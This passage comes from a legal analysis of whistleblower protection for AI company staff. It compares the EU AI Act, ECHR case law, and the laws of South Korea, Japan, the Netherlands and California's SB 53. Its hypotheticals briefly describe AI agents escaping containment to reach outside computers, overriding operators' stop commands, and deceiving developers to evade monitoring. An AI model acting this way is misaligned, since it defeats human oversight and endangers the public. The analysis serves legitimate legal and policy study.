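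With these duties in force, many concerns that would once have been only about danger are also about a breach of law. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, gives the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity. Under the directive, the employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the security is inadequate. A colleague in the United States with the same concern might have to show that a theft was likely and fairly imminent.

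Article 55 may also help employees report unlikely harms, which is difficult under the American *Chambers* decisions. The researcher who sees a 2 per cent chance of mass casualties could report that her company never assessed that risk. The failure to assess it is a breach that has already occurred, even though the catastrophe is unlikely.

Her position is weaker if the company examined the risk, added safeguards and decided that a 2 per cent chance was acceptable. The Act doesn't set a maximum probability, so she would have to argue that the mitigation was so poor that it broke the law. Evidence that managers ignored a failed test would help. Disagreeing with the company about how cautious it should be probably wouldn't be enough, though European courts have not yet had time to settle what would be.

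Article 55 does not cover some other worries, such as a forecast about a model the company may train in three years, or a harm to a few users that is unrelated to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The most serious gap concerns models that the company has not released. Article 2(8), reproduced by ETO in its database of AI laws, excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. A company could therefore argue that nothing an unreleased model does in a test environment can infringe the Act. An engineer has two replies, though neither is sure to work. Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, so once the company releases the model, its earlier conduct may matter. Article 2(8) also doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions, which arguably covers tests of an agent that can reach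 the internet. If the company uses a powerful model only for its own research and never offers it to anyone in Europe, the engineer may have no breach to report.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel for people who work for or with providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* states that they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

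For its first eight months, the channel offered confidentiality but no protection from retaliation for reports about the AI Act. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that early users would be exposed to retaliation if their employers identified them. Since August 2026, people who report to the AI Office have had the same protection as those who report to a national authority. Someone who reports anonymously is also protected if the company later identifies them.

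The channel still accepts reports that the law does not protect. The Commission invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations", and AIWI, the support organisation that Karl Koch runs, advises that the office can assess a concern whether or not it amounts to a violation. An engineer could report an unreleased model that endangers the public without breaking the law, and then find that the law allows her employer to punish her for it. She might argue that the Commission's invitation gave her reasonable grounds to believe the directive covered her report. New York's confidential portal creates a similar problem.

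Protection also depends on where the employee works. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel if her company sells its models in Europe, but the directive normally wouldn't protect her because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it protects people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. A colleague in the Paris office could report the same conduct by the American parent company and be protected.

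The Commission's page on the channel gives no figures for how many people have used it. The AI Office can act on the reports it receives. Under the Omnibus, it is the only enforcer for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many chatbots and agents. For those systems, it can inspect premises in the EU, question staff, demand access to the system and impose fines.

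### The code of practice on retaliation

The AI Act lets providers show that they meet Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter goes further than the directive in one respect. It mentions not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks from the company's models, if the workers have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. This is a danger-based standard, and the engineer in A could meet it if her agent posed a systemic risk.

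But the provision is weak. The code lists non-retaliation as one example of what indicates a healthy risk culture, along with telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy. An earlier draft had made non-retaliation a commitment of its own. The worker can't sue under the code. If her company punishes her, the AI Office might consider that when judging whether the company is managing its risks properly, but this won't get her job back. The code also applies only to companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

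### From *Guja* to *Halet*

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and it can cover a whistleblower who has no breach of law to report. The Convention binds states, so a dismissed worker can't take her company to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. She sues the company in a national court and, if she loses, can complain to the Strasbourg court that the state failed to protect her.

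The court set out its test in *Guja v Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of the Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians had interfered in a criminal case against police officers. The office dismissed him. The court held that the dismissal violated Article 10, after considering six criteria:

- whether he had another effective way to report the matter
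- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the harm that the disclosure caused the employer
- whether he acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

Unlike Guja, who worked for the state, Raphaël Halet worked for a private firm, the Luxembourg branch of the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). His case reached the human rights court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges in 2023. He had given a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, which a French television programme used in a report on tax avoidance. They revealed nothing illegal. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. It accepted that the documents were genuine and that he had acted in good faith, but thought they contained too little that was new to the public to justify the harm to PwC.

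In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) the Grand Chamber disagreed by 12 votes to 5. It held that information can serve the public interest even when a debate is already under way, and that the tax arrangements of large companies were a matter of concern throughout Europe. It also widened the criterion on harm, requiring judges to consider everyone affected by the disclosure. In this case, that meant considering harm to PwC's clients and to the public interest in professional secrecy. The Grand Chamber found that the public interest in the documents outweighed these harms. Halet's fine was small, but the court thought that a criminal conviction, on top of the loss of his job, would discourage others from speaking.

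The part of the *Halet* judgment on reporting channels could matter a great deal to AI researchers. A worker should normally go to her superiors or an authority before the press. The Grand Chamber recognised that this makes less sense when the conduct is lawful and part of the employer's normal business, because there is no violation to correct. In that situation, going directly to the media can be acceptable. The Whistleblower Directive, by contrast, gives no protection to a worker who reports lawful conduct.

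### The court's scale of public interest

In *Halet*, the court also ranked disclosures by subject. Disclosures of unlawful acts carry the most weight, followed by disclosures of acts that are lawful but reprehensible. Information that feeds a public controversy about whether something harms the public interest carries the least. The court described this last category mainly in terms of how public authorities function, but it accepted that the conduct of private companies can also be a matter of public interest.

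An AI company's employees could have information to disclose at every level. A failure to report a serious incident to the AI Office would be unlawful. Releasing a model in a market with no relevant rules, after managers had seen its safeguards fail, would arguably be reprehensible. A plan to let AI systems carry out most of the company's research would be a subject of controversy, since informed people disagree about whether it is dangerous. The Strasbourg court gives some weight even to that last kind of disclosure, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the harm of revealing the company's plans.

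The worker also has to check her facts as carefully as the circumstances allow. In *Gawlik v Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital doctor who had read only the electronic files accused his superior of killing patients. The paper files, which he could have consulted, would have shown him that the suspicion was unfounded, and the court upheld his dismissal. An engineer who reports that an agent can reach the internet without first checking the network logs on her own computer might lose for the same reason.

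*Halet* is a poor basis for deciding whether to speak, because its six criteria and sliding scale leave a great deal to the judges. The court also considers good faith, which is irrelevant under the directive. Halet waited more than ten years after meeting the journalist before the court awarded him €15,000 in damages plus his costs. The court's judgments are more useful to a worker whose national court follows them from the start.

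### The four test disclosures in Europe

The table assumes that the employee works in an EU country and reports to the AI Office or through her company's official channel.

| Disclosure | Directive and AI Act | Article 10 of the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| A: an agent could reach outside computers | Probably, if the model is on the EU market and the company failed to control the risk; doubtful before release | Probably |
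| B: the company skipped promised tests | Yes, if Article 55 required them | Probably, if the tests were important |
| C: a product harms individual users | Only if the harm suggests a breach of a listed law or the AI Act | Probably |
| D: the company cut a researcher's bonus | No | No |

D fails under the directive without any public-interest test, because the listed fields don't include disputes about pay. It fails under Article 10 because the complaint serves only the researcher's own interest.

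The result in B depends on why the company promised the tests. If it chose them as its way of evaluating a model under Article 55, skipping them is good evidence of a breach. The company can answer that it used other tests that were just as good, but even if that is true, the employee is still protected if she had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. A promise that goes beyond what Article 55 requires is harder to rely on, unless it misled consumers and so broke EU consumer law.

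C is weaker under the directive than in New York or London. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including their age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that worsens a teenager's mental illness might fall under the ban, but the company will say it exploited nobody. The employee could also look for a breach of consumer or data-protection law. She can report the harm itself under Article 10, provided she removes users' names and medical details, since the court would otherwise count the damage to their privacy against her.

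In A, the engineer should try to find out before she reports whether the agent runs on a model that Europeans can already use, and whether her managers have known about the route to the internet without closing it. If both are true, she can report a failure to mitigate a systemic risk or to keep the model secure. If her managers began repairs the same afternoon, they have probably not breached anything. If the model is unreleased, Article 2(8) may defeat her claim under the directive, and she would have to rely on Article 10, under which her choice of recipient would matter. A newspaper article describing the route could help someone else use it, while a confidential report to the AI Office would do little harm.

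## South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands: public interest defined by statute

British law requires a disclosure to be in the public interest but leaves tribunals to decide what that means. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands define the term in their general whistleblower laws, which all cover private companies. South Korea and Japan each use a list of statutes, and a report counts if it concerns conduct that the state can punish under one of them. The Netherlands uses criteria, chiefly whether the wrong goes beyond personal interests and is structural, serious or extensive. The engineer in disclosure A has a reasonable claim under the Dutch criteria, but in South Korea or Japan she would first have to find a listed statute that her company has broken or is about to break.

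### South Korea's list

Under the Republic of Korea's *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011), a "violation of the public interest" must harm public health and safety, the environment, consumers or fair competition, and the state must be able to punish or sanction it under one of the statutes listed in a table attached to the Act. A violation that is likely to occur also counts.

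Many AI risks would meet the first condition. For example, an agent that could disable a hospital's computers plainly threatens public safety. But the engineer also needs a statute in the table, however serious the danger.

The table grew from 180 statutes in 2011 to 471 in 2023, according to *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), a commentary on the Act by the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC), the agency that protects Korean whistleblowers. The latest count is 497, from the ACRC's November 2025 presentation *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea*.

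Adding a statute requires an amending Act. The largest expansion, in 2020, raised the number of listed statutes from 284 to 467, according to Asia Economy's *'n번방' Public Reporting Enabled*. The headline refers to the "Nth Room" case, in which members of online chat rooms traded videos of sexual abuse. Sexual violence against children under 13 had long been a crime, but the whistleblower law did not cover reports of it until this expansion. The ACRC had proposed some of the additions in 2018, and they took effect in November 2020.

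Moon reports in *Public Interest Reports Expanded to 'All Illegal Acts'... Anti-Corruption Commission Seeks Opinions* that in 2021 the ACRC was considering a simpler rule covering every illegal act, which it discussed with groups that support whistleblowers. Four years later, the ACRC was still counting designated statutes. The broader rule would have removed the wait for a new law to be added to the table, but the engineer in A would still have needed an illegal act to report.

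When someone reports a listed violation, the ACRC can order a company to cancel disciplinary action against them or to pay them money it has withheld. Anyone who reveals a whistleblower's identity without consent faces up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $36,000.

One of the ACRC's examples suggests that safety testers could be protected when they report problems that it is their job to find. A compliance officer at an asset management company reported that the chief executive had invested in a firm in which his wife had a stake. The chief executive revealed the officer's identity to staff, and the ACRC referred him to prosecutors. Detecting such conduct is normally a compliance officer's job, so the ACRC evidently did not exclude the report from protection for being part of the officer's duties. In another case, an employee reported that his company had hidden an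 industrial accident, and prosecutors then charged him with helping to hide it. At the ACRC's request, the court halved his fine and suspended it. An AI engineer could need similar leniency if she had helped to build the system she reports.

Recent reform proposals have mostly concerned how well the system works for people it already covers. A whistleblower who reports to the police or a regulator must apply separately to the ACRC for protection, and few do. *복기왕 국회의원, 공익신고 뒤 ‘혼자 버티는 구조’ 바꾼다* (Jeong 2026) describes a bill from the legislator Bok Ki-wang that would connect the two steps automatically. The government has also made payments more generous. In December 2023 Asia Economy reported plans to raise the maximum reward from 200 million to 500 million won and the maximum compensation from 20 to 30 per cent. Compensation depends on the public money a report recovers, so it would do little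 for an engineer whose warning prevents an accident.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), it applies to companies that provide generative, high-performance or "high-impact" AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists separate articles on transparency, safety, and the duties of companies that provide high-impact systems. Other articles set criminal penalties and administrative fines.

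It is unclear whether the whistleblower table includes the AI Basic Act. The ACRC's count of 497 dates from two months before the Act took effect. The legislature had passed the Act by January 2025 and could have added it to the table in advance, but the count alone does not show whether it did. An engineer in Seoul would have to check the current table before relying on the whistleblower law. If the AI Basic Act is not listed, she would have no protection under that law for reporting even a flagrant breach of the Act's safety duty, unless the same conduct also broke a listed statute.

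If the Act is in the table, the engineer still has to show that the state can punish or sanction the particular breach. Shin & Kim describe enforcement through administrative fines and corrective orders. Suppose the government can fine a company for a safety failure only if the company ignores an order to correct it. The company might argue that the original failure carries no sanction and is therefore not reportable. The engineer could reply that a corrective order is itself a sanction. She has the better argument if the whistleblower law treats corrective orders as sanctions, which she would want to know before reporting.

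The EU closed a similar gap with Article 87 of its own AI Act. Korea's legislature could do the same with a one-line amendment to the table.

### Japan: offences under about 500 statutes

Japan passed its Whistleblower Protection Act in 2004. *公益通報者保護法の一部を改正する法律の概要と実務への影響* (2025), a Japanese article on the latest reform, explains that the Act followed a series of corporate scandals, including mislabelled food and concealed product recalls. Companies had hidden breaches of existing consumer and safety laws, so it was natural for the Act to list such laws.

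The Act's term for a protected disclosure translates literally as "public interest report", but the worker does not have to prove a public interest. The listed statutes must instead protect people's lives, bodies, property or other interests. The Cabinet Office's summary, *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026), puts their number at about 500. A report counts only if it concerns conduct that carries a criminal penalty or an administrative fine under one of them. The Act names a few, including the Penal Code, and the cabinet adds the rest by order. Japan can therefore extend its list without a new Act of parliament, but South Korea cannot.

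The list covers varied subjects. A copy from Nara Prefecture (奈良県) includes statutes on veterinary nurses, offensive smells and the tracing of individual cattle.

The Japanese text in Japanese Law Translation's *公益通報者保護法* (2004) requires that the violation have occurred or be "just about to occur". This is stricter than South Korea's "likely to occur" and could exclude a warning about an agent that will run next month. The worker also loses protection if her purpose is improper, such as making an illicit gain or harming someone. Resentment alone need not disqualify her, but the company might cite it as evidence that she meant to harm her manager.

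The evidence she needs depends on whom she tells:

- To report to her employer, she only has to think that there is a violation.
- To report to a government agency, she needs reasonable grounds, such as documents or something she saw. If she lacks them, she can submit a written statement with her name and other details.
- To report to a newspaper or another outside recipient, she needs reasonable grounds and an additional reason, such as a well-founded expectation that her employer would punish her for reporting internally.

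Outside recipients must be people the whistleblower needs to tell to prevent the violation or limit the harm. An evaluator such as METR could perhaps qualify, since its staff might identify a fault that a journalist could not.

### The 2025 reform

Japan amended the Act in June 2025, and the changes take effect on December 1, 2026. If a company dismisses or disciplines a worker within a year of her report, the law will presume that it did so because of the report. Chambers' *Summary of the 2025 Amendments to the Whistleblower Protection Act* predicts that this will add considerably to companies' burden. A manager who dismisses or disciplines a worker for reporting could be sentenced to up to six months in prison or fined up to ¥300,000. The company could be fined up to ¥30 million, but that is very little for a frontier developer, and the risk of a personal conviction may do more to make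 its managers cautious.

The reform also extends protection to freelancers, which matters in AI because companies often hire outside specialists to test their models. It addresses practices that discourage reporting, too. Watanabe (2026), in *改正公益通報者保護法の指針・指針解説を踏まえた実務対応*, advises companies to review their non-disclosure agreements and the pledges they ask departing staff to sign. OpenAI's former exit agreements would be an example of what to look for.

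PwC's *令和7年公益通報者保護法の改正* (2025) groups the changes under four aims: better reporting systems inside companies, more types of protected worker, fewer obstacles to reporting, and stronger deterrents and remedies. An engineer who reports a listed offence will be much better protected after December 1, but none of the changes extends the Act to warnings about lawful dangers.

### A law with no offence to report

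Under Japan's AI promotion law, also passed in 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate problems and give advice. The law creates no offences or administrative fines, so adding it to the whistleblower list would make no difference.

Japan chose this approach to encourage the development of AI, but it has a side effect on whistleblowers. A legislature can reasonably decide that it is too early to write binding safety rules for a new technology. It might still want employees to be able to warn the government about accidents, perhaps even more so because there are no rules. If whistleblower protection depends on a list of laws, the legislature can't protect those warnings without also writing binding rules.

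An engineer in Tokyo would have to look for an offence elsewhere, most likely in the Penal Code. Crimes of attacking computers generally require intent, and a company that runs a badly contained agent usually doesn't intend an attack. Professional negligence is a crime if it causes death or injury, but nobody has been hurt in A, so the engineer would have to show that a death or injury was just about to occur.

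A list of statutes protects an employee who warns of a new risk only after the legislature has regulated that risk, attached a sanction to the rule and put the statute on the list. South Korea has regulated AI safety but may not have listed the statute. Japan can list a statute quickly, but it has not yet created a relevant offence.

### The Dutch criteria

The Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 revised an earlier law and implements the EU directive, but it also covers wrongs that EU law doesn't. The definition of a wrong, printed in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2023), includes:

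- a breach of EU law, or a danger of one
- a breach of a statutory rule, or a danger of one
- a breach, or a danger of one, of an employer's internal rules, if they impose a concrete obligation and the employer adopted them on the basis of a statutory rule
- a danger to public health, to people's safety or to the environment
- a danger to the proper functioning of the public service or of a company, as a result of improper conduct

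For everything except a breach of EU law, the public interest must be at stake. The Act says that this is "in any case" so if the conduct "does not affect only personal interests" and is part of a pattern, structural, serious or extensive. One grave incident can therefore be enough, and so can a series of smaller ones. The words "in any case" suggest that other facts might show a public interest, although a worker would be unwise to depend on that.

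The Act sets no minimum likelihood for a danger, which should help an engineer who reports a small risk of disaster. But the conduct itself must be serious or extensive, and her company may argue that it wasn't serious because running an agent in a test environment is routine and nothing has gone wrong. She would answer that the seriousness of a decision depends partly on what it could lead to. Her answer is more persuasive if she can show that managers knew about the fault.

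The phrase "as a result of improper conduct" comes at the end of a long sentence in the Act about several dangers, so a company could also argue that it applies to all of them. The engineer in A would then have to prove that the company behaved improperly as well as dangerously. The official guidance on wetbeschermingklokkenluiders.nl (2023) lists the dangers separately and attaches the phrase only to the functioning of the public service or a company. On that reading, a danger to people's safety is enough, provided the public interest is at stake.

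The last item on that list may cover a case that is difficult in New York and London. An agent that could only delete files at another company might not endanger anyone's health or safety, but it could endanger the functioning of "a company", which the wording does not limit to the worker's own employer. The engineer would also need to show improper conduct, for example that her managers left the agent running after she told them about the fault.

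*Wet bescherming klokkenluiders*, the accounting firm BDO's guidance for private employers, says the main exclusion from the Act is an employee's individual conflict with her employer, because a broader interest must be at stake. It adds that the Act can protect self-employed workers, job applicants, trainees and contractors as well as employees. The guidance does not bind courts, but it closely follows the statute's wording.

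*Wet Huis voor klokkenluiders verbetert de positie van de klokkenluider niet* (2016), an article on the earlier Dutch law, predicted that few employees would qualify as whistleblowers because the public interest had to be at stake. Its examples of serious wrongs, taken from the parliamentary debates, were fraud, corruption and cronyism. The prediction is reasonable for workplace complaints but applies less to frontier AI, where the worry is usually about harm to many people outside the company.

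### The four test disclosures

The table covers cases where the employee has reported to a recipient the law allows and has met the law's standard of evidence. It includes only the three whistleblower laws.

| Disclosure | South Korea | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an agent could reach outside computers | Only if a breach of a listed statute is likely | Probably not | Probably |
| B: the company skipped promised tests | Only if the state can sanction this under a listed statute | Only if this was an offence under a listed statute | Yes, if EU law required the tests |
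| C: a product harms individual users | Only if the harm suggests a breach of a listed statute | Perhaps, as criminal negligence | Probably |
| D: the company cut a researcher's bonus | Probably not | Perhaps, as unpaid wages | No |

In B, the employee could use the Dutch item on internal rules, since a developer's published safety framework is a set of internal rules. If the company adopted the framework to comply with a statute, and it contains a specific promise to run certain tests, skipping them could be a wrong even if no statute mentions those tests. The employee would also have to show that the omission was serious or part of a pattern. If the company wrote the framework voluntarily, this item would not apply, and she would have to report a danger instead.

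In C, a chatbot that worsens the mental illness of several teenagers endangers people's safety and suggests a pattern, so the case fits the Dutch criteria well. If the employee knows of only one case, she needs to show that it was serious. Korean law protects consumers' interests and public health, but she still has to identify a listed statute. In Japan she could report the harm as professional negligence, since the injury has already happened, though it would be hard to prove that a conversation with a chatbot caused it. But she only needs to think there was an offence if she reports to her employer, and reasonable grounds are enough if she reports to an agency.

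As in California, D may qualify in Japan although A probably does not. The Japanese list includes labour statutes, and an employer can commit an offence by not paying wages that are due. South Korea probably avoids this result because its Act also requires harm to one of the named public interests, and one person's bonus affects none of them. The Netherlands excludes D as a personal matter, but the result could change if the company had systematically underpaid hundreds of researchers in breach of a statute.

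### Certainty and reach

The usual argument for a list, that people can look up the answer, is partly true. A lawyer can tell an engineer in Seoul whether a statute is in the table, and a "no" is useful if she is about to risk her career. But she first has to work out which of nearly 500 statutes might apply, and then whether the particular breach carries a sanction. Few engineers could do this without help, and getting help may mean showing confidential documents to someone else.

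The Dutch criteria are shorter but leave more to judgment. *Veilig voor de melder?* (2025), a review of how the Act is working, criticises the definition as complex and hard to understand. The Act protects a worker who has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is correct, but she may still be unsure whether what she describes legally counts as a wrong. The review points out that this uncertainty matters because other kinds of report receive less protection.

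As in Britain, the public-interest test is most uncertain for borderline workplace problems, such as a manager who bullies two people or a department that often breaks a minor rule. An engineer whose logs show that an AI agent could interfere with a hospital is more likely to worry about whether her evidence is strong enough, and she would have the same worry if the statute listed the violations it covers.

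The growth of the Korean table is good evidence that a list limits which reports a law protects. The table has gained 317 statutes since 2011. Some of them probably didn't exist then, but others covered well-known crimes, as the 2020 expansion shows. The Act did not protect people who reported breaches of a statute until the legislature added that statute to the table. Criteria avoid this delay because a court can apply "a danger to the safety of persons" to a capability that nobody had thought of when the legislature wrote the law.

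Under the Dutch Act, an employee who can identify a breach of EU law still doesn't have to show a public interest. Suppose an engineer in Amsterdam reports that her company has left an AI agent able to reach the internet, in breach of the AI Act. The company replies that it hasn't released the model, so the AI Act doesn't apply. In a country that had only copied the directive, that reply might defeat her claim. In the Netherlands she can also argue that the agent endangers people's safety, whether or not the model is on the market.

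## California's SB 53: protection for reports of catastrophic risk

California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it does not protect the engineer in disclosure A. Since January 1, 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected frontier developers' safety staff when they warn of a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. The act added these protections to the state's Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2, which define catastrophic risk partly in numbers.

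### The definition of catastrophic risk

The definition is in section 1107, which FindLaw reproduces. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is foreseeable and material
- the way a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) would materially contribute to the harm
- more than 50 people would die or be seriously injured, or property damage and losses would exceed $1 billion
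- a single incident would cause that harm
- the incident would follow one of three pathways

The pathways describe what the model does in the incident:

- it gives expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
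- it evades the control of its developer or user

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), explains that each pathway represents a capability that used to require human expertise. A search engine might lead someone to papers on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can also explain how to make one.

Because the definition includes the words "storage" and "use", it covers models the company has never released. An engineer can therefore report a danger from a model her company runs only for its own research. The EU's AI Act may not cover such a model.

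The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Under section 1107.2 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.2*), a loss of equity value is not property damage, so an accident that reduced a company's market value by $5 billion would not meet the $1 billion threshold through that loss alone.

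### Two worked examples

Suppose a frontier developer supplies an AI agent to run machinery in 100 factories. An engineer finds a fault that sometimes makes the agent override an operator's command to stop. She expects the fault to cause one accident at each factory over the coming year, with two people seriously injured in each. Her warning does not describe a catastrophic risk because no single accident would injure more than two people, even though the total of 200 would be four times the threshold.

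She could argue that the company's release of the faulty agent is the single incident and that all 200 injuries arise from it. But the Act describes an incident as one in which the model is evading control, which suggests each accident counts separately. Her argument would be much stronger if one software update were likely to make all 100 agents fail within the same minute.

In the other example, a security researcher thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her company's agent will attack a payments network and steal $2 billion. Her concern meets the $1 billion threshold because the threshold applies to the size of the possible harm, not to the expected loss, which is $20 million. A colleague's concern about a $900 million theft does not meet it, even though he sees a 60 per cent chance of the theft and the expected loss is $540 million, 27 times as much.

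The researcher still has to show that a 1 per cent risk is "material", and the Act sets no minimum probability. A judge might take the word to mean substantially likely, in which case the Act would not protect her report. Another judge might find a 1 per cent risk material because the possible loss is so large, as a 1 per cent risk of a bridge collapsing would be. The second reading better suits a law about rare disasters, since few catastrophes look likely beforehand, but the researcher would risk her job by relying on it.

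### A danger to public health or safety

Section 1107.1 protects an employee who reports a catastrophic risk only if she has reasonable cause to believe that, as a result of that risk, the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety." She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong about the danger.

This is nearly the wording of the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, with the order of the adjectives reversed. California judges do not have to follow the *Chambers* decisions on the federal phrase, but they might borrow from them. If they do, an employee would have to address probability twice, once to show that the risk is material and again to show that the danger is specific.

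The words "health or safety" are also a problem for the security researcher. The theft she describes would exceed $1 billion, but it might not endanger anybody's health or safety. Read literally, the section does not protect her report. She could reply that this reading gives the $1 billion figure hardly any purpose in a chapter about whistleblowers. The company could answer that the figure still matters for an attack on a power grid, which might cause $1 billion in damage and endanger many patients without seriously injuring more than 50 people. The company probably has the better argument. The researcher should therefore say in her report who would be in danger if the payments network failed, for example patients whose pharmacies could not order medicines.

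### Who counts as a covered employee

Section 1107.1 protects only a "covered employee", defined as one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
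- the developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the most detailed analysis of these provisions, says the class of covered employees could be large or small. It could include any employee with some responsibility for information security, since that employee arguably addresses the risk of stolen model weights. On a narrow reading, only the team that works on catastrophic risks qualifies.

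SB 53's rule on who is protected is close to the reverse of *Garcetti*, the US Supreme Court decision that denied protection to what public employees say as part of their jobs. Under SB 53, a safety tester is protected because looking for catastrophic risks is her job, while an accountant who sees the same logs is protected only if the logs show a violation of law.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving each of them a written notice to acknowledge every year. An employee's signed acknowledgment is good evidence that the company considered her covered, and much stronger evidence than a posted notice.

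SB 53 does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, even though, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, frontier companies often use contractors to test their models for safety. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee. The law's definition of who is covered also does not mention former employees, so someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position could not be sure of protection for a report made after leaving.

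The employer must also be a frontier developer, and a company qualifies once it starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet this test. That number may have risen since, but employees at other companies may not be able to tell from public sources whether their employer qualifies.

### Recipients, contracts and the anonymous channel

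A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a person with authority over her. She can also report to another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A company lawyer who is neither her superior nor a covered employee may not qualify. The statute does not list newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, even when the danger is imminent.

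The Act does not define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means the state or the federal one. The state Attorney General is a much more natural reading, because the section lets employees report through that office's whistleblower hotline.

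Reports of critical safety incidents go to a different agency, California's Office of Emergency Services. Section 1107.1 does not protect a covered employee who warns that office of a danger that breaks no law. The general law does protect her if she reports a suspected violation there, because it covers reports of violations to any government agency.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to adopt, enforce or enter into any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It also forbids contracts that prevent her from making reports protected by California's general whistleblower law. OpenAI therefore could not use an exit agreement to stop a safety tester from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not stop the company from asking her to promise not to criticise it to journalists.

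Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by covered employees. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and, at least quarterly, share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, but she needs reasonable cause to sue over retaliation. If she sends a sincere but poorly supported warning and her manager identifies and dismisses her, she may have no claim, even though she used the channel properly. The Institute for Law & AI adds that nothing expressly bars a company from trying to identify her, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel.

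### Bringing a claim

A covered employee must show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

She can also ask for a temporary injunction before trial, such as an order that keeps her in her job. The judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would discourage other employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Keeping her job could be worth more to an engineer than damages several years later, because some of her shares might vest in the meantime.

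It is less clear what she would receive if she won. Luskin notes that the section does not explicitly provide for back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that the Act does not void agreements to take disputes to private arbitration. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, assumes that employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer. A court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

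The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for a breach of the Act's transparency rules. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of that revenue.

### The four test disclosures

The table combines SB 53 with section 1102.5, the general law, and assumes a permitted recipient.

| Disclosure | Covered employee | Other employee |
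|---|---|---|
| A: an agent could reach outside computers | Only if the harm could be catastrophic or the company has broken a law | Only if the company has broken a law |
| B: the company skipped promised tests | Yes, if SB 53 binds the company to its framework | Yes, on the same condition |
| C: a product harms individual users | Only if the harm suggests a breach of law | Only if the harm suggests a breach of law |
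| D: the company cut a researcher's bonus | Perhaps, as unpaid wages | Perhaps, as unpaid wages |

The agent in A fits the pathways well, since it might evade its developer's control or carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the scale of the harm is harder to establish. Copying files from a software archive would probably not cause $1 billion in damage. The engineer has a reasonable case if she has evidence that the agent could reach the control systems of a hospital network or a chemical plant.

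She may do better to report a violation of the Act, because she then doesn't have to estimate how many people the agent might hurt. According to the Assembly committee, a large developer's safety framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If her company's framework promises an isolated test environment and managers have knowingly left a gap in it, she can report that the company has violated its framework and therefore the Act.

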